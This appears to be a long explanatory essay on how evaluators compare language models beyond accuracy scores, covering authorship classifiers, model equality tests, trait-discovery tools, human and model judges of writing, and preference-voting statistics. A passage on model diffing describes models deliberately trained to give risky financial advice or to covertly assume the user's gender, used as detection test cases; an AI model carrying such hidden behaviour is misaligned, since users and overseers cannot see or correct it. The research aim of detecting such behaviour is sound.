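Much of what people ask a language model to write, such as a cover letter or a summary of a meeting, has no answer key, so an evaluator can't calculate churn. Counting answer disagreement doesn't help either, because even a single model will usually write two different letters if it gets the same request twice. The evaluator has to collect many answers from each model and test whether answers from different models differ more than answers from the same model. If they do, someone still has to describe the difference and check that the description is right.

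### Guessing which model wrote an answer

If two models wrote in exactly the same way, nobody could tell their answers apart better than chance. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained the classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

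In Sun and colleagues' tests, the classifier could barely tell apart answers that one model had written under two different sampling settings. It was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models from the same family were easier to tell apart than that, but harder than models from different families. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier identified the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

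To find out what gives a model away, Sun and colleagues altered the answers from the five models and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

| Change to the answers | Correct author |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Formatting and punctuation removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting kept (headings, lists, bold type) | 73.1% |
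| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is almost enough to identify the model. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But the classifier also did well after paraphrasing and translation, which replace most of the words, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well. This is plausible, though a paraphrase usually keeps an answer's length, examples and order of points, all of which a classifier can use. Accuracy fell much further after summarising, which removes more of these features.

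High accuracy shows that a difference is consistent, but the difference may still be trivial. If one model began every answer with "Certainly!" and another never did, a classifier could separate them perfectly even if the rest of their answers were identical. The real models came fairly close to this, since a classifier could reach about 50% accuracy from only the first token of an answer.

Some of these habits come from the training examples. Sun and colleagues took two pre-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and trained both on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and the classifier distinguished the copies with 98.9% accuracy.

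### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A classifier of this kind works best with thousands of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that needs far fewer. It is for a user who suspects that a provider has altered the model it claims to offer. The user picks about 25 prompts and, for each one, collects about ten answers from the provider and another ten from a trusted copy of the model.

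The test compares two answers position by position and counts how often they have the same token in the same place. It averages this similarity over pairs of answers to the same prompt and combines the averages into a distance between model A and model B:

distance = (average for two answers from A) + (average for two answers from B) − 2 × (average for one answer from each)

Suppose two answers from A match in 30% of positions on average, two from B in 34%, and one from each in 22%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.20. If A and B were the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

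Chance alone will produce some distance. To see how much, the user can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two sets probably come from different models. Matching by position is crude, since one extra word at the start of an answer shifts everything after it, but it detected differences with fewer answers than the more elaborate measures Gao and colleagues tried.

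When models were compressed or hidden watermarks were added to their output, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%, so a pass is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The test always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of the swaps between some closely related models.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's originals. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so a user who had benchmarked Perplexity's version would have learned little about Meta's model.

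*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test for the same purpose, the Rank-based Uniformity Test. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the provider's answer among the copy's answers. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test requires access to the copy's probabilities, so it suits open models.

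Such a test will almost always show that two rival models differ, which the user already knows. The distance between them is more informative. Gao and colleagues calculated distances between 13 models and found that models from the same family were usually closer together than models of the same size.

### A map of 32 models

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, measured distances on a much larger scale. They gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to models released in 2026. A separate program then turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The distance between two models is the distance between their embeddings for the same prompt, averaged over all the prompts.

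The distances have no natural unit, but they can be compared with each other. The closest two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart, and the furthest two were 111.8 apart. GPT-2 was on average 88.5 from the other models. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. Qiao and colleagues got much the same result with three other embedding programs, and when they compared the answers token by token.

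Models that are close together on this map can differ widely in ability. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, is much more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released almost two and a half years earlier. The outliers were GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-72B, a capable model from 2024. An unusual answer format or a fault at the provider could put a model that far out, so an evaluator who sees this should read some of the answers before drawing conclusions.

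Newer models were closer to models from other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between release date and distance. Qiao and colleagues take this as a sign that models are becoming more alike. GPT-2, the oldest and most distant model, may account for a good part of the correlation. The prompts may account for more of it, because they come from 13 public benchmarks and most have a short correct answer. As two models improve, both give the correct answer more often, so their answers match more often, even if the letters and essays they write remain as different as before.

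Each model also answered each prompt only once, so part of every distance is ordinary variation between runs.

### Putting a difference into words

A distance doesn't show a buyer whether one model is more formal, more cautious or wordier. A person can find out by reading pairs of answers side by side, but this is slow, and an early impression can bias the rest of the reading. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to read the answers instead. It defines a "vibe" as a trait on which two models' answers can differ, such as formal versus friendly.

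VibeCheck first gives GPT-4o small batches of prompts with both models' answers and has it propose traits on which the answers differ. It merges the proposals and keeps the most common ones. Two cheaper models then judge a separate set of answers, deciding for each pair which answer shows more of a given trait, or neither. Each judge sees every pair twice with the order reversed, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck then returns to the pairs where the traits found so far don't identify which model wrote which answer, and has GPT-4o propose more traits from them.

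Dunlap and colleagues set three criteria for a useful trait:

- It is well defined, meaning that different judges agree on which answer shows more of it. VibeCheck measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa and drops any trait below 0.2, which is a lenient threshold.
- It differentiates the models, meaning that one of them shows more of it fairly consistently. If model A is the friendlier in 50% of pairs and model B in 20%, with the rest tied, the score is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. VibeCheck drops traits that score below 0.05.
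- It matches what users care about, meaning that it helps to predict which answer they prefer. VibeCheck doesn't drop traits that fail here, but measures afterwards how well the whole set predicts preferences.

The main trial used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Llama 3 70B did about as well there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, despite lower scores on benchmarks such as MMLU. VibeCheck found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. From these traits, VibeCheck could identify Llama's answer 80% of the time and predict the user's preference 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing in both cases.

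Dunlap and colleagues also tried a list of ten traits that GPT-4o had written without seeing any of the answers. Using this list, they identified the model 72% of the time and predicted preferences 61% of the time. Searching the answers for traits therefore helped to tell the models apart, but not to explain what users liked. A buyer in a hurry could reasonably start from a standard list.

Dunlap and colleagues also tested VibeCheck on mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had solved correctly, so a benchmark would have given the two models the same score. The traits that VibeCheck found were enough to identify which model wrote a solution 97% of the time. Llama put its steps under headings and explained even simple arithmetic at length, while GPT-4o wrote continuous prose with more mathematical notation.

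### What the describing model misses

A language model that looks for differences can overlook some. In an earlier study, 200 people compared answers from ChatGPT with answers written by humans and listed the differences. VibeCheck found most of those differences when it ran on the same material. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts, and that ChatGPT kept to the literal question while people digressed or guessed at what the asker really wanted. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed these differences because it had the same weaknesses. They also warn that two runs of VibeCheck can produce different lists.

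A second approach uses a sparse autoencoder, and so relies less on which differences a language model picks out. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a model's internal activity, as the model processes a text, into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as table formatting or risky advice. To compare two models, researchers run the answers of both through a third model and look for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

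In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with an improved method related to VibeCheck. In their improved method, a language model lists the differences in every pair of answers, a clustering program groups similar differences, and the language model sums up each group in a sentence. They ran both methods on answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a model judge check each description on 500 new prompts.

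Each description received two scores. Frequency is the share of new pairs in which the judge sees the trait at all, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the expected model shows more of it. One tested model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 pairs. Describing the model's answers as shorter had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%.

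Earlier work combined how often a trait appears and how accurately it identifies the model into a single score, which can hide important differences. A trait that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does a trait that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The first could be a rare but dangerous behavior, while the second barely distinguishes the models.

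The two approaches differed mainly in how general their descriptions were, and neither did better on frequency or accuracy. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model found that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method found more pipe characters and hyphens, the symbols that make up a table. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the finding by counting the answers that contained tables, which were 0.7% of the older version's and 13.9% of the newer one's. Only the language model detected that the altered Qwen wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

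Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences, wrote the summaries and judged them, so a trait that it tends to overlook could drop out at any stage. The high accuracies would not reflect the omission. A judge from another company would help, as would using a simple program to count whatever it can.

Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Neither method found this assumption, though both correctly reported that the model's answers were shorter and worse, a side effect of the training. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed the assumption, and even on those it rarely showed. Testing for a particular behaviour therefore requires prompts that could bring it out.

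*BehaviorBox* (2025) runs both models over the same existing text, instead of comparing their own answers, and records the probability each assigns to every word in context. It then looks for groups of similar words and contexts in which one model predicts better than the other, and labels the groups. In principle, this could show that one model is better at predicting dates in legal documents, a difference that might never appear in a sample of conversations. But the method needs the models' probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and a model that predicts other people's text better won't necessarily write differently.

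### Alike in ideas, different in wording

The classifier results suggest that each model writes distinctively, but other researchers have found that models' free answers are very similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", in which time was either a river or a weaver. They warned that models like these could narrow human creativity.

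*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and reanalysed answers from 43 models in the original project. It confirmed that the answers were concentrated, but not that they formed two clusters. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the old ones. Weaving was one of many uncommon comparisons, appearing in only 3.3% of the old answers. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics tested.

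Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the measure of similarity, which is based on embeddings and is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same content. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that two answers had converged, because answers to unrelated prompts typically score about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers were therefore more alike than the shared prompt alone would make them, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

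It is also unclear whether people would do any better. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody has collected reliable human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot with paid participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Even if the similarity is real, it is compatible with the classifier's success. Two models might both compare time to a river, but only one puts the metaphor in bold and offers to write another. A classifier would tell these answers apart even though a person sorting by idea would group them together. It can also combine many weak clues. Suppose an answer contains 21 independent clues, each of which points to the right one of two models 65% of the time. Choosing the model that most clues point to would be right about 92% of the time.

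The metaphor experiments show signs of both similarity and difference between models. In the 15-model set, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of these came from five models. Any user would notice this difference, even though the river metaphor dominates the whole set. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models. If each model's answers resembled only one another, all 50 would have come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, they would have come from about 22.

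The wording of the request affects how alike the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models either to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach, or to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea for a topic then fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and roughly twice as many answers had no idea clear enough to classify. Someone comparing two models for creative work should therefore use the instructions they will use in practice, since two models that both choose the river may choose different metaphors when told to avoid it. Readers would still have to judge whether the less common metaphors are any good.

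## Judging writing, tone and nuance

A job rejection letter can be accurate, grammatical and complete but still cruel. An evaluator comparing rejection letters from two models can use an answer key to check the names and dates, but not to check how kind the letters are.

People agree much less about what makes writing good than about what makes an answer correct, and the same reader wants different things from a contract and a eulogy. This is probably why OpenAI and Every's testers disagreed about Astra's prose. Some qualities also depend on the whole text. A program can count the adjectives in a ghost story, but the count won't show whether the ending is frightening, because that depends on everything before it. Testers can pay expert readers, collect votes from the public or have another model grade the writing, and these methods can produce opposite judgments of the same texts.

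### What a writing score measures

Construct validity is how well a test's scores reflect what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test qualities such as personality that they can't observe directly. A test of writing quality that gave points for long words would have low construct validity, however accurately it counted them.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Exact matching against a reference answer was the most common scoring method, used at least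 in part by 81%, compared with 17% for model judges and 13% for human ratings. Exact matching can't judge how well a letter is written, so most of these benchmarks couldn't have tested letter writing.

One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests of the same quality agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two social bias benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and that order should be less similar to a reasoning benchmark's ranking. But safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

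Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks with the same subject. This could easily happen with writing tests too, since two tests that use the same model judge may rank models alike because of the judge's preferences, even if neither measures good prose. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that needed human graders, so their results can't show how common the problem is for writing.

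### Experts and general readers

A tester who pays people to rate texts needs to know how far they agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures this by comparing two kinds of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole set. Suppose two readers each mark the same ten stories as good or poor. They disagree about two stories, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. Half of their 20 marks are "good", so two marks picked at random would differ 10 times in 19, which makes *D*ₑ 0.53 and alpha 0.62. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction, but alpha also works with more than two readers, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a disagreement between 1 and 5 should count for more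 than one between 4 and 5.

Readers can agree closely about whether a text has a particular feature. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from earlier studies of human raters. Trained coders who marked parody in television scenes reached an alpha of 0.82, and annotators who marked where people revealed something personal in forum posts reached a kappa of 0.88. Judging quality is a different task, because people can agree that a scene is a parody and still disagree about whether it is good.

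Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared expert and general readers. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample texts. The writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. A group of 131 college-educated members of the public judged the same pairs.

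Chakrabarty and Dhillon then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison. For each pair, a majority of three experts or five general readers decided which passage was better written. The results show how often the human passage won:

| Origin of the AI passage | Human passage won among experts | Human passage won among general readers |
|---|---|---|
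| Model with instructions and samples | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o trained on the author's books | 37.8% | 31.1% |

Going by the first row, a tester would draw opposite conclusions about the models depending on whom they asked. But majority voting makes the experts look more united than they were. If each expert independently chose the human passage 73.5% of the time, a majority of three would choose it 82.7% of the time.

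*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analyses the individual judgments, apparently with the same experts' data but with 516 general readers. It reports an odds ratio of 0.13 for the experts and describes this as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one, which squares the ordinary odds. The experts still strongly preferred human writing, choosing it about 73% of the time, a little under three times as often as AI writing. General readers chose the AI passage about 57% of the time.

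The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers often preferred a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and the imagery, and more often pointed to particular lines. One general reader objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. Wallace is famous for long sentences, so the objection is a poor criticism of the imitation, though it is good evidence about what this reader enjoys.

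Careful reading seems to detect real features of a text. Two experts who separately read the same imitation of Annie Ernaux both complained that it explained too much, and two who read an imitation of Cheryl Strayed singled out the same image. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the 516 general readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that experts are important for such tasks.

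That conclusion depends on whose taste matters. The experts were all between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had similar training, so they may agree partly because they were taught to admire the same conventions. They also wrote the human passages, which presumably followed those conventions. Their opinion would be useful to a literary publisher, but a company that sends reminders to customers should probably ask some of those customers instead. The models date from 2024, and the passages were too short to test plot, so the results are better evidence about readers than about the prose of current models.

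How a tester summarises readers' ratings can decide which writer wins. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people rated 30 Korean essays, some by students and some by language models. All three gave the models' essays higher total scores on average, but they agreed less about natural phrasing and creativity than about the total. For creativity of expression, the students' essays received one more positive rating than those of the model Qwen2. But Qwen2 had two essays that most readers rated positively, and the students had one. Either difference is too small to mean much, but a tester could report it as a win.

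### Votes on pairs of answers

Most people find it easier to choose between two letters than to give one of them seven out of ten. Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena rely on this, and they usually combine the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each competitor a score and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

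P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 0.41 gives model A about 60% of the votes, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. The usual Elo formula uses the same curve on a different scale. A computer finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

The ranking can cover models that voters never compared directly. If model A gets 60% of the votes against model C, and C gets 60% against model B, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The predicted odds of A beating B are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is about 69% of the votes. This works only if the voters share roughly one order of preference. It fails if A beats C because its answers are funny and C beats B because its answers are short.

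Voters may also favour an answer because it is longer or has more headings and bold type. The usual correction, often called style control, adds these features to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* + *wd*)))

Here *d* is the difference in a feature such as length, and *w* is the weight that voters appear to give it. The computer estimates *w* along with the scores. This is possible because each model's answers vary in length. If A does much better than usual when its answer is longer than B's, *w* will be large.

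Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and 0.30 of that 0.41 comes from A's answers typically being longer. Correcting for length leaves a lead of 0.11, so A's expected share of the votes is about 53% when the answers are equally long.

The correction can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it includes a useful warning, but the formula counts the warning as extra length, just as it counts padding. It also applies one average weight to every answer, although a reader who likes a long explanation of a tax rule may hate a long text message. A buyer should compare the rankings with and without the correction. If two models swap places, the buyer will learn more from reading the answers that caused the swap than from either score.

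### A tie between two groups of readers

Suppose half of readers choose model A nine times in ten, and the other half choose model B nine times in ten. Each model gets 50% of the votes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores. The scores would also be equal if no reader preferred either model. A company that gave everyone model A because of the tie would, nine times in ten, give half its readers the answer they like less.

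Measuring agreement between readers doesn't reveal the problem either. Two readers from the same group agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two from opposite groups agree 18% of the time. The average is 50%, exactly what indifferent readers would produce, so kappa is zero in both cases. The tester has to ask each reader more than once:

| Measure | All readers indifferent | Two opposed groups |
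|---|---|---|
| Votes for model A | 50% | 50% |
| Two different readers agree | 50% | 50% |
| One reader makes the same choice twice | 50% | 82% |
| Readers who choose the same model at least 8 times in 10 | 11% | 93% |

The very low kappa among Chakrabarty's general readers is hard to interpret, because they may have chosen carelessly or may have had firm but different tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected diverse tastes to lower agreement, but the kappa alone can't show that they did. To find out, someone would have to check whether individual readers kept choosing the same kind of passage.

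*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) introduces a version of the Bradley–Terry model that can find such groups. Instead of fitting one ranking to all the votes, it fits several, called components, and estimates how many of the votes each one accounts for. The paper applies it to human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. One component, with 59% of the weight, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, put doctors and executives ahead of them, a conflict that a single average ranking would have hidden. A third accounted for the remaining 15%.

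Individual language models show something similar. Seven open models compared pairs of people in these dilemmas many times, with the order and wording of the options varied. Qwen 3.6 35B and gpt-oss-20b had similar average rankings, but some of their components disagreed. Some components of DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20b agreed, even though the two models' average rankings were dissimilar. Two models with similar average rankings may therefore give a user quite different answers on a given occasion.

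A component can reflect confusion about a fact rather than a considered point of view. When the same models compared the populations of American cities, DeepSeek placed Denver third of 50 in two components and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the country, so these components are mistaken. Nobody has independently checked what the components in the moral dilemmas represent, and some of them may reflect confusion too.

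### Rubrics and model judges

Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid experts $75 for ten judgments of writing quality. At that rate, three expert opinions on each of 1,000 pairs would cost $22,500. A model judge costs far less. The tester usually gives it a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark, and has it score every answer.

Language models did poorly in early tests of literary judgment. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five collections of people's preferences between texts into a Writing Quality Benchmark. The leading language models of the time chose the text people had preferred about as often as random guessing would. Smaller models did better after training on professional writers' edits to AI prose. Current models are much more capable in general but may not be better at judging writing, so testers should compare a model's judgments with readers' before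 relying on it.

*LLM Review* (2026), a study of science-fiction stories, describes three ways to check the judge's scores, from 0 to 5, against the average scores of human readers. Rank correlation shows whether the judge puts the stories in the same order as the readers. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement shows whether the scores themselves match. A Bland–Altman analysis gives the average difference between judge and readers, and the range within which about 95% of the individual differences should fall.

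Rank correlation and absolute agreement can give different results. If readers give three stories 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 but the absolute agreement is only 0.67. A Bland–Altman analysis shows the reason, which is that the judge scores every story one point higher than the readers do. This wouldn't affect a comparison of two models if both gained a point, but it would if the judge scored only one of them too high. The tester should therefore calculate the average difference between the judge's and readers' scores separately for each model.

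Judge models can favour one model because its answers are long or because they resemble the judge's own writing. Testers can check for a length preference by adding a few sentences that add no information to some answers and seeing whether their scores rise. They can check for a style preference by repeating the scoring with a judge from another company. If the two judges pick different winners, human readers have to decide which model's answers are better.

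Comparing a judge with the average reader can also hide disagreement among readers. If half the readers give a joke 1 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3. A judge that gives it 3 matches the average exactly, even though no reader gave it that score. Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that keep the variation in subjective ratings instead of reducing the ratings to one number.

A judge may not even be consistent with itself. Chawla and colleagues also had their seven models compare 50 jokes, two at a time. Some models' choices went in circles, with one joke beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the pattern, even when the prompt and the order of the jokes stayed the same. If a judge's choices go in circles when it compares models' answers, the model that ranks first can depend on which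 pairs the tester chose.

### Which criteria fit into a rubric

A rubric works only if someone can describe the quality in words that the judge will apply as intended. Spangher and colleagues tested this with 1,270 criteria. They gave one model a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and had it label a set of texts yes or no. A second model saw the texts and labels, but not the criterion, and wrote down the rule it inferred. The first model then labelled new texts twice, once using the original criterion and once using the inferred rule. The more closely the two sets of labels matched, the better the inferred rule had captured the criterion.

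Spangher and colleagues repeated this with pairs drawn from 14 open models of increasing ability. They judged success by simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| Result as the models became more capable | Criteria | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the standard | 321 | Devices in one part of a text, such as a set-up and punchline |
| Still improving | 884 | Structure across a whole text, such as the coherence of a fictional world |
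| Levelled off below the standard | 65 | Qualities tied to a group or identity, such as comic voice |

Only about a quarter of the criteria had reached the standard. Most of the others may reach it with stronger models if the trend continues. The 65 that levelled off stayed below the standard even when Spangher and colleagues tried GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models. Adding a few labelled examples to the instructions barely helped.

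People often do better on those 65. Earlier studies had measured human agreement on 37 of them, and it was moderate or high for about three quarters of those 37. For instance, annotators largely agreed on who the target of a dark joke was. A tester could reasonably have a model judge the punchline and ask readers from the right community to judge the comic voice.

The method tests whether two models understand a criterion in the same way, not whether they understand it as people do. If both took "warm" to mean "contains an exclamation mark", they would agree perfectly but be useless as judges of warmth. Spangher and colleagues did find moderate correlations between better transmission and better agreement with human labels.

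### Three voice agents with almost the same task score

On the phone, a model's manner can matter as much as its success at the task. Many automated phone agents turn the caller's speech into text, pass the text to a language model, and read the model's reply aloud. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests the language model used in such agents. The researchers, who work at the company Smallest AI, ran seven models through 490 simulated calls in seven languages, with callers making requests such as moving a delivery date.

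Half of the overall score covers the task. A program checks whether the model used the right tools with the right details, and a model judge checks points such as whether the caller had consented. The other half covers the conversation. A separate judge rates whether the replies were relevant, whether the model remembered what the caller had said, and whether a speech program could read the text aloud. This judge isn't given the task, so completing it can't raise the score for a clumsy conversation.

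Three of the models were within half a point of each other on the task:

| Model | Tool use, checked by program | Other task criteria, judged by model | Task score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 58.6 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 54.2 |
| gpt-5.2 | 65.5 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| qwen3.8-27b | 64.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 36.3 |

gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.2 had the same task score, but their conversation scores were 18 points apart. The tie was also partly a coincidence, since gpt-5.6-luna was worse at using tools and better on the other criteria by about the same amount.

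The transcripts show problems that callers would have noticed. gpt-5.2 said nothing during 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls, so callers would have heard silence. It also ended 460 of 461 calls without saying goodbye. In 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, qwen3.8-27b wrote mostly in the Latin alphabet, which a Hindi speech program can't read properly.

These faults are serious but obvious. A simple program could count the silences or detect the wrong alphabet, and a company could cover the silences with a recorded "one moment, please". The large gap is therefore good evidence that a task score can miss what a call is like, but much weaker evidence that anyone can measure tact. A buyer would need to fix these faults and test again to see whether the rest of the conversation differs.

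Mishra and colleagues tested their two judges, both Claude Opus 5, with pairs of transcripts that differed in one planted fault. In one pair, the agent repeated a question the caller had already answered. The conversation judge rated the faulty version lower every time. However, no human raters have yet scored the calls without knowing which model produced them, and each model went through each scenario only once. A copy of gpt-5.2 played the caller in every test, which may have helped or hurt gpt-5.2 as an agent.

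### What happens when a quality gets a score

Abilities that benchmarks don't measure are easy to neglect. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter discusses GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model that he and others found more sensitive to people's emotions. He considered this a real advance because he works on AI that supports patients and had repeatedly seen language models produce text that would upset patients. A journalist suggested to him that such abilities seem less important because standard benchmarks can't assess them. Reiter thought this reasoning was circular, since a lack of interest in measuring an ability makes it seem unimportant, which further reduces interest in measuring it.

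On this view, an imperfect score for tone is better than none because it gives developers a reason to work on tone. The prose experiments give this view some support. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* used models trained on professional edits to choose between possible improvements to a text, and professional writers broadly agreed with the choices. If experts can identify what is wrong with a paragraph, developers can train a model to make those mistakes less often.

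Developers risk training models for whatever the raters reward. General readers in the Chakrabarty experiments often rewarded prose that was easy to follow, so a model trained on their votes would probably learn to write smoothly and avoid anything that needs a second reading. Experts can have the same preference. One of the writers, after learning that they had preferred some AI passages, told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier text over the more original one. Two models trained on such judgments could both score higher while becoming harder to tell apart.

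Training a model for the score also makes the score weaker evidence of quality, as it does on any benchmark. A rubric that rewards acknowledging the user's feelings may measure tact quite well at first. Once developers train for it, the model may open every answer with a sentence of sympathy, even when the user only asked for a train time.

A buyer can reduce the problem by testing with requests and readers that the developers have never used. Reiter would go further and measure what happens when people use the system. A hospital choosing between two models for its discharge letters could give each model's letters to a random half of its patients, then compare how many in each group ring back confused or upset.

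## Measuring values and conduct

Most benchmark tasks tell a model what to do, and the score records how often it succeeds. Instructions at work usually leave more to the model's judgment. Suppose a model filling in an expenses claim finds that a receipt is missing. It could ask the employee, leave the item out or invent a plausible amount. Any decent model can do all three, so a test of ability won't show which it will choose. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when several ways are open. To measure one, an evaluator has to record how often the model chooses each option.

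A lack of ability can look like a disposition. A model that never noticed a missing receipt can't mention it, however honest its reports usually are. The evaluator can separate the two by first asking both models to list any missing receipts. If both find the gap when asked, but only one mentions it unprompted, the difference is in disposition. An instruction such as "Never estimate an amount" might also remove most of the difference between two models, so a buyer should test them with the instructions it will use in practice.

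### Conflicts between values

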